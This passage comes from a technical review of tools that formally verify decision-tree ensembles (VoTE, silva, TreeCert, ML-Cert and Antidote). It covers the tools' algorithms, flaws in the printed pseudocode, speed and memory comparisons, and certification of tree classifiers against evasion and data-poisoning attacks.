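| Round | Piece as printed | Sum | Piece cut to the region | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
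| 1 | [2, 4] | [−2, 4] | [2, 4] | [−2, 4] |
| 2 | (−∞, 3] | [−3, 4] | [2, 3] | [1, 4] |
| 2 | (3, +∞) | [1, 1] | (3, 4] | [1, 1] |

In the printed version, the piece (−∞, 3] includes inputs below 0, where tree 2 returns −5, so the piece stays inconclusive and the algorithm reports that the classifier is unstable. Restricting the pieces to the region being verified makes both sums in round 2 positive, and the algorithm reports that the classifier is stable.

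Adding a third tree that always returns 0 makes the error more visible. The printed algorithm then examines the piece (−∞, 0], where the sum is −3, and returns it as a set of counterexamples, although none of its points lies in [2, 4].

The missing intersection also undoes earlier splits. After the second tree, a newly created piece is one leaf box of that tree, and it may again overlap several leaves of the first. Even after the last round, such a piece might still overlap several leaves of some tree.

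A separate error occurs at the last tree because the algorithm computes labels for a piece before splitting it, and so never computes labels for the pieces that the last split creates. For example, suppose there is a single tree with three classes, and a region reaches two leaves with scores (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.36, 0.3, 0.34). Class 1 wins in both. The score intervals are [0.36, 0.5], [0.3, 0.4] and [0.1, 0.34]. Class 3 is eliminated because its upper bound of 0.34 is below 0.36, but class 2 remains because its upper bound of 0.4 is above 0.36. The algorithm splits the region into the two leaves, finds no tree left, compares the old set {1, 2} with {1}, and reports that the tree is unstable.

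This second error does no harm once the pieces are cut correctly, provided there are two classes whose scores always add up to the same total, as probabilities do. By the last round, each inconclusive piece reaches a single leaf in every earlier tree. Real inputs then attain both ends of each score interval, so if both labels remain possible, each is the label of some real input.

Neither error can produce a false proof of stability. The leaves reachable from a piece always cover that piece, so the list still covers the region, even when it covers too much. If the algorithm finds no labels outside C(x), then no input in the region receives such a label.

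The treatment of ties doesn't fit the paper's example either. Step 3 returns a piece only if it shares no label with C(x). The altered 7 has the labels {2, 7}, so any piece containing it shares the label 7 with the original, and step 3 would never return that piece. If no other piece led to a counterexample, the algorithm would report instability in step 6 without returning anything. Yet Ranzato and Zanella state that they obtained the image from silva's output, which suggests that the program differs from the pseudocode here.

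These defects are in the printed text, and nothing shows that the tool shares them. In their 2021 description of silva, Ranzato and colleagues stack the trees instead of keeping a list of pieces. Each leaf of one tree becomes the root of a copy of the next, so the forest becomes a single huge tree. Each leaf at the bottom collects all the conditions on the path from the top, which has the same effect as the missing intersection. It also has one score per class, so there is no last split to check. silva's robustness figures on MNIST are close to VoTE's, which would be surprising if silva's boxes routinely extended beyond the region. The C code is public, so anyone who intends to rely on silva can compare it with the pseudocode.

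The stacked version also has the advantage that regions with closed ends are enough, because it tests directly whether some point of the region meets a leaf's conditions and never has to describe the leaf as a box. For example, [2, 4] contains a point with x > 3 because its upper end exceeds 3.

### Why the corrected algorithm is complete

Ranzato and Zanella's main theorem states that if the domain is exact for every split in the forest, Algorithm 1 reports "stable" exactly when the forest is stable on γ(a). The examples above show that this is false for the printed version, but two changes make it true. In step 4, for each reachable leaf, the algorithm should start from b and apply the splits on the path to that leaf, which gives exactly the part of b inside the leaf. After the last tree, it should compute Ĉ(b) once more for every piece and report "unstable" if any result contains a label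 outside C(x).

As with VoTE, the corrected algorithm always stops because it uses each tree only once, and a report of "stable" is correct because the pieces cover the region.

Now suppose the algorithm reports "unstable". If it stopped early, it found a piece in which no input gets any of the labels of x, so every input in that piece is a counterexample. Otherwise, some piece still had a label outside C(x) after the last tree. That piece was inconclusive in every round, since a piece with Ĉ(b) = C(x) stays unchanged and gives the same result each time, so the algorithm split it by every tree. Because the splits are exact, the piece contains only inputs from the region, and they all reach the same leaf in each tree. Each class therefore has a single score throughout the piece, and Ĉ(b) is the true set of labels for every input there. One of these labels is not in C(x), so any input in the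 piece is a counterexample.

The last step fails if the splits are sound but not exact. A piece might then include points from a neighbouring leaf or from outside the region, and the extra label could belong to those points alone. Even with exact splits, the theorem applies to γ(a), so γ(a) must match the attacker's region. If γ(a) is a box around a ball, a counterexample might lie in a corner that the attacker cannot reach.

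### Pieces without legitimate inputs

The proof also assumes that every piece other than ⊥ contains a legitimate input. If pixel brightness must be a whole number, a piece such as (4, 4.5] contains none, and if it had the wrong label, a verifier would report a counterexample that no real image matches. Rounding each interval's endpoints inward to whole numbers would show that the piece is empty.

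A more common case arises with one-hot encoding, in which exactly one of K yes/no features is 1. For two colours, the valid inputs are (1, 0) for white and (0, 1) for black. The smallest box that contains both is [0, 1] × [0, 1], which also includes the invalid inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Ranzato and colleagues illustrate the problem with two trees that each cast one vote. The first votes for label 1 if the "white" feature is 1 and for label 2 otherwise. The second votes for label 2 if the "black" feature is 1 and for label 1 otherwise. Both trees give white the label 1 and black the label 2, so changing the colour changes the label, and silva correctly reports that the forest is unstable. Ranzato and colleagues instead attribute this verdict to the impossible input (0, 0), where the trees disagree.

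A small change to the example produces a false alarm. Suppose the second tree votes for label 1 if the "black" feature is 1 and for label 2 otherwise, and a third tree always votes for label 1. White and black both get label 1 by two votes to one. At (0, 0), however, the first two trees vote for label 2 and outvote the third. A box analysis would therefore find a counterexample, although no legitimate input is one.

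To avoid such errors, Ranzato and colleagues combine boxes with a second domain, which requires every encoded feature to be 0 or 1 and the features for each category to sum to 1. In the colour example, this leaves only (1, 0) and (0, 1). The combination is called a reduced product, and each domain in it can remove values that the other has kept. The reachability test and the abstract classifier stay the same because the framework accepts any domain.

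### The dispute over VoTE

Ranzato and Zanella named three weaknesses of VoTE: it is limited to boxes and not designed as an abstract interpretation, its soundness and completeness lack a formal proof, and it does not output counterexamples. VoTE's papers only partly support these criticisms.

The point about boxes is accurate for the program, but the definitions in the 2019 refinement paper are broader. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define an abstract mapping as any set of inputs paired with any set that contains all their outputs, which is the usual soundness condition, and use boxes only in the implementation. By 2021, they included abstract interpretation in the background to their method. Although silva's framework is more general, the README lists no domain for splits that combine several features, so for ordinary users the two tools handle much the same trees.

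Ranzato and Zanella were right that VoTE's complete algorithm had no formal proof, but its bounds did have one. In the 2019 preprint they cite, which lists a soundness proof among its contributions, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani prove that the one-pass output bounds are sound when the ensemble's final step is monotone. The proof does not cover the search that uses these bounds or justify the use of softmax. In the refinement paper, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani argue briefly that the algorithm is complete because, once no tree is left, each box has exactly one output and is therefore conclusive.

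Their own paper is open to a similar criticism, because they describe silva as having a formal proof of soundness and completeness, but the conference paper states its lemmas and theorems without proofs. The framework's contribution is a list of what a domain must provide, above all exact splits. The 2019 papers on VoTE contain no such list.

The claim about counterexamples conflicts with Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's VoTE preprint, in which the tool reports the failing box as a counterexample. Ranzato and Zanella may have based their claim on the program they ran rather than the paper, but they do not explain the discrepancy. According to the README in Ecosyste.ms, silva can write one box of counterexamples to a file for each unstable input, so both tools are described as returning the same kind of evidence.

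## What the two tools could verify, measured 2019–2021

The time and memory that VoTE and silva need depend on the number of trees, their depth, the number of features and how the trees were grown. Most of the evidence comes from three data sets: simulated vehicle collisions, the MNIST digits, and Sensorless, which contains measurements from electric drives.

### Vehicle collisions

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested the first version of VoTE on models that predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The six inputs give the vehicles' relative position, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and how fast each vehicle is turning. A simulator supplied 30,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples. Each ensemble had 20 or 25 trees, and every input could change by up to ε = 0.05, which is 5% of the range for most inputs and 2.5% for the turning speeds, which run from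 −1 to 1.

Deeper trees were more accurate but less robust. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suspected overfitting, so they made 25 noisy copies of each training example, kept the original labels, and trained new models on the enlarged set. The table gives the results for 25-tree models trained with and without the noisy copies.

| Model | Depth | Accuracy (%) | Robustness (%) | Verification time (s) |
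|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 10 | 90.0 → 89.1 | 50.3 → 60.0 | 286 → 904 |
| Forest | 15 | 92.9 → 92.2 | 35.1 → 42.4 | 1,651 → 12,833 |
| Forest | 20 | 94.5 → 93.7 | 29.6 → 32.7 | 2,520 → 53,387 |
| Boosted | 5 | 93.8 → 93.1 | 40.4 → 46.2 | 2 → 4 |
| Boosted | 10 | 95.7 → 94.7 | 34.0 → 34.2 | 69 → 142 |
| Boosted | 15 | 96.0 → 94.8 | 33.8 → 32.5 | 511 → 1,642 |

Noise made every forest more robust but made the deepest boosted ensembles slightly less robust. It also slowed verification, increasing the time for the deepest forest from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that many branches in the original forests stopped short of the maximum depth. Those forests therefore had fewer combinations of leaves to check, which could explain why verifying them took less time.

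Even a perfect collision detector would score below 100% here, because some test examples are near misses. A small change in position or speed would turn them into real collisions, so their label should change. The noisy training data has the same problem, and some copies probably have the wrong label.

These times come from the version of VoTE that listed every feasible combination of leaves. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani repeated the test after adding interval bounds to the search. For 25 trees of depth 15 trained on the original data, the time fell from 1,637 seconds to 2 seconds for the forest and from 576 to 5 for the boosted ensemble. They did not rerun the forests of depth 20 or the models trained on noisy data, so it is unclear how much the bounds would reduce the 15 hours.

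### MNIST with every pixel free to change

The first version of VoTE could not handle noise in all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tried to list all the feasible combinations for just five trees over the whole input space, but stopped the run after 72 hours, before it finished. They then limited the noise to one 5 × 5 window at a time.

With interval bounds, VoTE could check whole images. A forest of 50 trees of depth 10 was 80.8% robust when the noise was confined to a window, but 31.4% robust when it could affect every pixel. The whole-image check took 7,636 seconds, and VoTE did not finish checking any ensemble of 75 trees of depth 10 within the seven-hour limit. In one of the longer runs, a single image accounted for 34% of the time.

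Ranzato and Zanella ran silva on the 10,000 standard test images, letting the brightness of each pixel change by up to 1. They gave silva one second per image. The ± figures in the table account for images that silva could not decide in that time.

| Trees | Depth | Accuracy (%) | Robustness (%) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 76.1 | 18.0 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 5 | 85.6 | 19.2 | 6.9 |
| 25 | 25 | 96.2 | 39.3 | 28.8 |
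| 50 | 25 | 96.5 | 43.0 ± 1.5 | 874 |
| 50 | 50 | 96.6 | 41.2 ± 1.4 | 826 |

Even the best forest in the table was unstable on more than half of the images under a change that nobody could see. These forests chose their splits by entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes are. Forests that used the Gini measure instead were less stable. With 25 trees of depth 25, they were stable on 31.8% of images, compared with 39.4% for entropy.

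Ranzato and Zanella report that stability peaks at depth 25 and then falls, which they attribute to overfitting. The figures for 25 trees support this pattern, but for 50 trees the ranges at depths 25 and 50 overlap.

For a forest of 50 trees of depth 10, silva took 0.44 seconds per image on average. The slowest tenth of images averaged 4.36 seconds and accounted for nearly all of the total time.

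### Forests against boosted trees

In their comparison of silva with VoTE, Ranzato and Zanella used silva to measure robustness on MNIST and got about 91–94% for boosted ensembles and 16–30% for forests. They do not explain the gap.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had found that their own boosted ensembles were only 8.5–16.1% robust under the same noise, which is worse than their forests. For 50 boosted trees of depth 10, the two groups report almost the same accuracy, 95.7% and 95.6%, but robustness of 16.0% and 94.0%.

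One likely difference is the learning rate, which controls how much each new tree adds to the sum. Both groups trained their boosted ensembles with CatBoost, and Ranzato and Zanella kept its default rate. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had raised the rate to 0.5 in their first study because the default gave poor accuracy, and they probably kept that setting. Neither group tested whether the rate affects robustness. Threshold positions could also matter, since a black pixel that rises from 0 to 1 crosses a threshold at 0.5, but neither group reports how often the trees split there. Until someone separates these causes, the MNIST results don't show that boosting itself makes a classifier robust.

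The ranking partly reverses on Sensorless, a data set with 11 classes and 48 features scaled from 0 to 1. Ranzato and Zanella allowed each feature to change by 0.01 and checked 10,000 test examples.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Accuracy (%) | Robustness (%) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 35 | 5 | 89.8 | 34.4 | 48 |
| Forest | 20 | 15 | 99.9 | 20.3 | 26 |
| Forest | 35 | 10 | 99.7 | 26.2 | 833 |
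| Boosted | 20 | 6 | 98.5 | 29.0 | 109 |
| Boosted | 25 | 7 | 98.9 | 14.7 | 8,203 |
| Boosted | 30 | 7 | 99.1 | 13.7 | 24,699 |

Ranzato and Zanella conclude that forests are more accurate, more stable and faster to verify on this data. The claim about stability depends on which models one compares. The boosted ensemble of 20 trees of depth 6 was more robust than every forest with accuracy above 99%. The only more robust forests had depth 5 and accuracy of about 90%. Ranzato and Zanella again don't explain why the ranking differs from the one on MNIST.

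With 25 boosted trees of depth 7, silva decided 99.79% of the examples in under 30 seconds each, but the slowest took 23 minutes. The structure of CatBoost's trees may explain why a few examples were so slow. CatBoost uses the same test at every node on a given level of a tree. If each of the seven tests uses a different feature, a region with points on both sides of every test reaches all 128 leaves.

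### Two speed comparisons with opposite results

Ranzato and Zanella reported that silva was about 1.7 times as fast as VoTE on a forest of 50 trees of depth 10, and about 6.6 times as fast on 100 boosted trees of the same depth. A year later, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani reran both tools and found VoTE faster on both models. In each cell of the table below, silva's figure comes first and VoTE's second.

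| Model | 2020 time (s) | 2021 time (s) | 2021 peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 × depth 10 | 20 / 11 | 51 / 21 | 4,479 / 96 |
| Forest, 50 × depth 10 | 4,353 / 7,704 | 6,664 / 4,101 | 51,344 / 127 |
| Forest, 75 × depth 5 | 8,289 / over 7 hours | 9,710 / 7,860 | 51,328 / 68 |
| Boosted, 100 × depth 10 | 147 / 974 | 136 / 83 | 9,591 / 155 |
| Boosted, 150 × depth 10 | 9,459 / over 7 hours | 7,745 / 6,795 | 34,589 / 231 |

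For the first comparison, Ranzato and Zanella trained separate ensembles for each tool with the same stated settings and regarded the small differences in accuracy as random. Robustness differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, and they wrote that finding out why would require a close look at VoTE's source code. But separately trained ensembles can themselves differ in robustness and in how hard they are to verify.

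The time limits also differed. On the two largest models, silva had a limit of 60 seconds per image, while VoTE had seven hours for the whole test set and no limit per image. A few very hard images could therefore use up VoTE's time. The comparison did not measure memory use.

In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani converted Ranzato and Zanella's models to VoTE's format. They ran both tools on the same type of machine, with the same 60-second limit per image, and measured time and memory with the same command. VoTE was faster on eight of the ten models and tied on the other two, both small boosted models. It also left slightly fewer images undecided. They used VoTE 0.2.1, the release that accompanied their 2019 refinement paper, so later improvements to VoTE cannot explain the change.

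Each comparison was run by the makers of one of the tools, who found their own tool faster. The second is the better test because it used identical models and limits, but the difference in speed was modest. On the forest of 75 trees, which took longest, VoTE was 1.2 times as fast as silva. Much of the total time on that forest was spent on undecided images, which took 60 seconds each. VoTE had 84 of these and silva had 91. Without them, VoTE would be about 1.5 times as fast.

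The difference in memory is much larger. On that forest, VoTE used 68 MB and silva used 51,328 MB, or 755 times as much. VoTE finishes one piece of a region before it starts the next, while silva keeps a list of unfinished pieces. silva used clearly less memory on only one model, a small boosted ensemble, where it used 81 MB and VoTE used 141 MB.

Low memory use makes it practical to check many images at once. Using 32 processor cores instead of one cut VoTE's time on the forest of 75 trees from 7,860 seconds to 296, a factor of 26.5, while its memory use rose only to 104 MB. It left 95 images undecided instead of 84, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani attribute to interference between the cores. Smaller models sped up less. For example, the factor was about 15 for 50 trees of depth 5. The two researchers did not try silva on 32 cores because of its memory use. Thirty-two parallel runs at silva's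 peak memory use would need about 1.6 terabytes, four times what the largest machines in the cluster had.

### What a verdict covers

A proof about a converted model is useful only if the conversion is correct. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked theirs by converting each model from silva's format to VoTE's and back, then comparing the result with the original file. They call this translation validation, and they found no discrepancies. The method can miss an error that the return conversion undoes, such as swapping the two branches of every split. Because it starts from silva's files, it also does not check whether those files match the classifiers that the training libraries produced.

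On every model where the two tools decided the same number of images, they also reported the same number as robust. This gives some independent support for the conversion and suggests that the tools' different treatment of ties, and of changes of exactly ε, rarely matters in practice.

Rounding is another possible source of error. By 2021, VoTE had switched from 32-bit numbers to model files with 64-bit scores. Silva's files stored 32-bit whole numbers, which silva converted to 64-bit fractions during the analysis. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added the same conversion to VoTE for the rerun.

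Arithmetic precision can affect the predicted label. For example, suppose one tree gives the digit 2 a score of 0.1 and the digit 7 a score of 0.3, a second tree gives them 0.2 and 0, and each tree divides the rest equally among the other eight digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, so 2 and 7 tie. In 64-bit arithmetic, the sum is slightly above 0.3, so 2 wins. A proof made at one precision may therefore not hold for software that uses the other.

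Both tools also check boxes of real numbers, which contain images that no camera could produce. A black pixel, for example, has the interval [−1, 1]. The negative values don't affect the result, because training places thresholds between observed brightness values. No threshold lies below 0, so −1 follows the same branches as 0.

Fractional pixel values can cause false alarms. If one tree splits at 4, halfway between 3 and 5, and another splits at 4.5, halfway between 4 and 5, they create the piece (4, 4.5], which contains no real image. Proofs of robustness still hold, but the reported percentages may understate robustness against real images. No one has measured by how much.

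### Larger models

Later tests of silva show that extra time and memory help only up to a point. In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues ran it on about 4,200 test images, using a forest of 101 trees of depth 6 that distinguishes the digits 2 and 6. They allowed a change of 0.015, which is nearly four grey levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Limit per image | Undecided images |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 434 |
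| 1 minute | 190 |
| 2 minutes | 168 |
| 3 minutes | 166 |
| 10 minutes | 166 |

Raising the time limit from three minutes to ten settled no further images. At ten minutes per image, silva left 342 images undecided with 4 GB of memory and 168 with 100 GB. With limits of one minute and 64 GB, the whole run took 14,448 seconds.

Calzavara and colleagues tested silva on boosted ensembles in 2024, using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. At the largest change they allowed, their own verifier checked 500 pictures in 4 seconds, about a thousand times faster than silva. That verifier works only on large-spread ensembles, which need special training.

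*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) measured how verification time grows with model size. The study used the mixed-integer encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues with the open-source solver SCIP, not VoTE or silva. Its forests had 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9, and its six data sets included malware and payment fraud. Verification time rose steeply with both depth and the number of trees. Gerlach and colleagues describe the growth as exponential or as a large polynomial, but five values of each quantity are too few to tell which. Using a tenth of the trees made verification between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster.

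Gerlach and colleagues then compared eight ways of training an ensemble, six of them designed to resist evasion. On each data set, the slowest models took about 100 times as long to verify as the fastest. Ordinary boosted trees were among the fastest, and ordinary forests took about ten times as long. Forests trained on noisy data were often slower still, which agrees with the collision results from 2019. However, the researchers tuned the size of each model separately, so part of these differences may come from size rather than training method.

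For the two methods found most efficient to train, verification took 10 to 100 times as long as training. Developers tuning a model for robustness have to verify every candidate, so this time adds up quickly.

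## Abstracting attackers, training data and training, 2020–2021

VoTE and silva check boxes around an input, in which each feature can vary independently. Soundness, f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(g(a)), does not require γ(a) to be a box, or even a set of inputs. In 2020, one group used abstract interpretation to cover everything an attacker with a limited budget can do to an input. Another used it to cover every training set that might remain after the poisoned examples are removed. Ranzato and Zanella built silva into a training algorithm, first to make trees robust and later, with Urban, to make them fair.

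### An attacker written as a program

An L∞ region suits images, where a slight change to any pixel is equally hard to see, but it suits loan applications less well, because an applicant can misstate some facts more easily than others. In *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese therefore describe the attacker by a set of rules and a budget. Each rule names a feature, the range of values in which the rule applies, the amounts the attacker may add, and a cost. The attacker can use the rules in any order and as often as the budget allows.

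Their example has a budget of 10 and two rules:

- for a cost of 5, add any amount from −1 to 0 to x₁, provided x₁ is in [0, 10];
- for a cost of 4, add any amount from 0 to 1 to x₂, provided x₂ is in [5, 10].

The tree returns +1 if x₂ > 10. Otherwise it returns +1 if x₁ ≤ 5 and −1 if x₁ > 5. The input (6, 8) correctly gets −1, but applying the first rule once turns it into (5, 8), which gets +1.

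The tool, TreeCert, translates the tree and the attacker into Java. The tree becomes a set of nested if-statements, and the attacker becomes a loop that picks a rule at random, applies it if the feature's value and the remaining budget allow, and then either repeats or stops. The tree then classifies the altered input. If no run of the combined program returns a wrong label, no attack on the original input succeeds.

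Unlike VoTE and silva, TreeCert needs fixpoint calculations, because its model of the attacker contains a loop, even though the tree does not. If the calculation does not settle by itself, the analysis applies a widening operator, which forces it to stop by switching to a coarser description. For example, if the upper end of an interval keeps growing, widening replaces it with +∞.

### What a box loses

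TreeCert describes the attacker's results with polyhedra. To help the analysis, it adds a counter to the program for each rule, here r₁ and r₂. Each use of a rule reduces the remaining budget by the rule's cost, and no rule applies unless the budget covers it. For the input (6, 8), the analysis finds that the altered input x′ satisfies

5r₁ + 4r₂ ≤ 10,  6 − r₁ ≤ x′₁ ≤ 6,  8 ≤ x′₂ ≤ 8 + r₂.

So r₁ is at least 6 − x′₁ and r₂ is at least x′₂ − 8. Substituting these into the budget inequality removes the counters:

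5(6 − x′₁) + 4(x′₂ − 8) ≤ 10.

A box cannot represent the fact that a large change to one feature leaves less budget for the other. Suppose a different tree returns +1 if x₁ ≤ 5 and x₂ > 9.5, and −1 otherwise. To get +1, the attacker would have to use the first rule once and the second rule twice. This costs 13, which is more than the budget, so the tree is stable.

| Description of the altered inputs | Values it allows | Verdict |
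|---|---|---|
| Polyhedron | 5(6 − x′₁) + 4(x′₂ − 8) ≤ 10, with x′₁ ≤ 6 and x′₂ ≥ 8 | stable, since x′₁ ≤ 5 implies x′₂ ≤ 9.25 |
| Smallest box around the real attacks | [4, 6] × [8, 10] | undecided, since the box contains (5, 10) |
| Interval analysis of the loop | [−1, 6] × [8, 11] | undecided |

The last row is the worst because intervals don't record how the remaining budget depends on x₁ during the loop. After two rounds, the analysis has the remaining budget in [0, 10] and x₁ in [4, 6], but these intervals omit the fact that the budget is 0 when x₁ = 4. The analysis therefore allows the first rule again, and keeps allowing it until x₁ leaves the rule's range.

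Polyhedra can raise false alarms too. If the tree's threshold for x₂ were 9 instead of 9.5, the attacker would still need two uses of the second rule, at a total cost of 13. But the inequalities allow fractional counters, so the polyhedron contains (5, 9.2), with r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 1.2. In the paper's own example, the attacker cannot make x′₂ exceed 10, as Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese argue, but the inequalities alone allow r₂ = 2.5 and x′₂ = 10.5. Their verdict on (6, 8) is still right, because (5, 8) is a real attack.

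### How precise the attacker analysis was

TreeCert analyses the attacker once, leaving the original feature values as unknowns, and then fills in the values of each test record. It counts a record as an error if the analysis can't rule out a wrong label. Because the analysis is sound, this error rate is never below the rate the attacker can cause.

The experiments used single trees with at most 1,024 leaves and three public data sets, covering incomes from a US census, house prices and wine quality. On the census data, the attacker could use 5 units of budget to raise someone's capital gain by 200, or 10 units to raise their age or weekly working hours by 1, if the current value was at most 40. On the house data, the attacker could use 5 units to add 50 square feet of living space, or to make the construction date ten years later for houses built between 1900 and 1970. The researchers chose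 these rules by looking at the data, and they note that a real application would need experts to define the threats.

The true error rate comes from an older exact method that lists a finite set of representative attacks, chosen from the tree's thresholds. The table gives the results for the largest budgets.

| Data set | Budget | Error, no attack | True error under attack | TreeCert's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
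| Census | 80 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| House | 40 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Wine | 60 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The bound was never more than 0.02 above the true rate, but on the house data at budget 40, 8% of the records TreeCert flagged were false alarms. These false alarms matter little for estimating an overall error rate, but more for deciding which individual records are safe.

Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese removed most of these false alarms in *Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2022). Their new tool, ML-Cert, also handles logistic regression and small neural networks. It uses trace partitioning, which keeps separate descriptions for different paths through the program instead of merging them. ML-Cert separates runs in which a rule could apply to a feature from runs in which it could not.

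They illustrate the benefit of partitioning with the input (5, 11), whose second feature is outside the range of the second rule. Partitioning is not needed there, because the second rule can only raise x₂ and every value above 10 leads to the same leaf. It would be needed if the tree tested x₁ ≤ 10 instead of x₁ ≤ 5 and the input were (11, 7). The first rule does not apply to x₁ = 11, so x₁ stays at 11 and the label stays at −1. Without partitioning, the analysis computes only that x′₁ is in [11 − r₁, 11], which includes 10, so it raises a false alarm.

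Across 16 combinations of data set and budget, ML-Cert raised only 9 false alarms on trees. For a house-price tree with 256 leaves and a budget of 40, partitioning cut the number of flagged records from 419 to 364 and made the analysis faster. On the census data, partitioning did not change the number of flagged records, and it more than doubled the analysis time at the highest budget. ML-Cert's speed advantage over the exact method grew with the budget. For the house data with a budget of 40, listing the representative attacks took almost four hours, while ML-Cert took about six minutes.

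Calzavara and colleagues also tested ordinary L∞ attackers. Polyhedra helped with two of the three neural networks, cutting the number of flagged records from 392 to 277 on the house data, but they brought almost no benefit for trees. On trees with 256 leaves, intervals flagged the same number of records as polyhedra on the census and wine data, and 267 instead of 266 on the house data. The extra record is unexplained, though closed intervals could cause such an error at a threshold, as described earlier. Intervals took 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per record, compared with 0.13 to 0.27 for polyhedra.

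### From one attacked tree to many

Neither tool handles ensembles. Both papers leave them to future work and describe the extension as mainly engineering, which would involve translating every tree and then adding a few lines to combine the outputs. The result would be sound because every step is sound, but its precision is less clear.

Even on a single tree, the analysis raises false alarms when its polyhedra include inputs the attacker cannot produce. Ensembles add another source of false alarms because, after each tree, the analysis merges the descriptions from all reachable leaves into one polyhedron and loses some information about which inputs lead to which output.

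In the two-tree example from earlier sections, x is in [2, 4]. Tree 1 returns +2 if x ≤ 3 and −1 otherwise, and tree 2 returns −1 if x ≤ 2.5 and +2 otherwise. Let y₁ be the output of tree 1. Its two leaves give two horizontal segments in the (x, y₁) plane, one at y₁ = 2 for x from 2 to 3 and the other at y₁ = −1 for x from 3 to 4. The smallest convex polyhedron containing both is a parallelogram with corners (2, 2), (3, 2), (4, −1) and (3, −1). At x = 2.5, its lower edge is at y₁ = 0.5, although tree 1 actually returns 2. Tree 2 returns −1 at that point, so the analysis allows a sum of −0.5.

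The polyhedron's lower bound is closer to the true minimum of 1 than the −2 from interval addition, but it is still too low to prove that the sum is positive. Trace partitioning would prove this by keeping tree 1's two leaves separate. For a larger ensemble, keeping every leaf separate means tracking every feasible combination of leaves, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

In 2022, Calzavara and colleagues acknowledged that silva, unlike ML-Cert, handles ensembles and is complete. They pointed out that its completeness depends on restricting the attacker to the L∞ distance, since a box exactly describes the region such an attacker can reach. For a rule-based attacker, a user could give silva a box that covers all the attacks. Its proofs would still be valid, but its counterexamples, like (5, 10) above, might exceed the attacker's budget.

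### Sets of training sets

So far, the model has been fixed and only the input has varied. In data poisoning, an attacker tries to change the model by adding examples to its training data. Someone who collects data from the public may suspect that up to n examples are malicious without knowing which ones. A prediction for an input x is robust to this poisoning if removing any set of up to n examples from the training data and retraining would give x the same label.

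Drews, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2020), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, prove this by running the learning algorithm on a description of many training sets at once. In their tool, Antidote, an abstract value is a pair ⟨T, n⟩ of a training set and a number. It stands for every training set obtained by deleting at most n examples from T:

γ(⟨T, n⟩) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T ∖ T′| ≤ n}.

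If T has 1,000 examples and n is 10, the pair represents about 10²³ training sets, but the computer stores only T and n. The pair accounts only for added examples. If an attacker changed the label of a genuine example, T no longer contains the original, so deleting examples cannot restore it.

Drews and colleagues define the join of two pairs as

⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ = ⟨T₁ ∪ T₂, max(|T₁ ∖ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ ∖ T₁| + n₁)⟩.

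This is sound because a set from the first pair lacks at most n₁ examples of T₁ and may also lack every example that is only in T₂, so it lacks at most |T₂ ∖ T₁| + n₁ examples of the union. The other term covers sets from the second pair in the same way.

In this domain, any non-empty collection of training sets also has a best description ⟨T, n⟩, where T is the union of the sets and n is the largest number of examples in T that any one set lacks. The corresponding order is ⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊑ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ when T₁ ⊆ T₂ and n₁ + |T₂ ∖ T₁| ≤ n₂. A footnote in the paper gives a different condition, under which ⟨T, 2⟩ would not be below ⟨T, 3⟩. That contradicts the paper's examples but doesn't affect the paper's proofs, because the algorithm uses only the join and γ.

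### Learning a tree without knowing the data

Describing every tree that the learner might build would be difficult. Drews and colleagues avoid this by following only the path that the input x takes. At each level, their version of the learner

1. finds the split with the lowest score, that is, the one that best separates the classes;
2. discards the training examples on the other side of that split from x;
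3. repeats with the remaining examples, up to a fixed depth.

The prediction is then the most common class among the remaining examples. A split's score is the sum, over its two sides, of the number of examples on that side times their Gini impurity, Σ p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the share of those examples in class i.

Each training step needs a version that works on pairs (T, n). Discarding examples is easy, since it only requires removing them from T and capping n at the number left. Each class's share of the examples becomes an interval. Suppose one side of a split has 7 white examples and 2 black ones, and an attacker may have added up to two of these nine. Dividing the interval for the white examples, [5, 7], by the interval for all examples, [7, 9], gives a lower bound of 5/9. But removing two white examples also reduces the total to 7, so the real minimum is 5/7. Precision is lost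 for the same reason as in the earlier x − y example. Antidote uses the better bound, which it can calculate directly.

Choosing a split is harder because the best split may depend on which examples are malicious. Antidote calculates an interval for each split's score and finds the lowest upper bound. It keeps every split whose lower bound is no higher than this bound, since any of these might be the best. It separately handles splits that could leave one side empty. It then follows all the remaining splits.

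Drews and colleagues introduce the method with a training set of 13 numbers. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are labeled white, and 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are labeled black. The tree has depth 1, and the input is 5. Up to two training examples may be malicious, so there are 92 possible training sets. The table gives the scores calculated from their definitions.

| Split | Score on all 13 numbers | Score interval with up to 2 deleted |
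|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 10 | 3.1 | [0, 5.14] |
| x ≤ 11 | 4.2 | [1.25, 6.56] |
| x ≤ 4 | 6.4 | [1.33, 13.78] |

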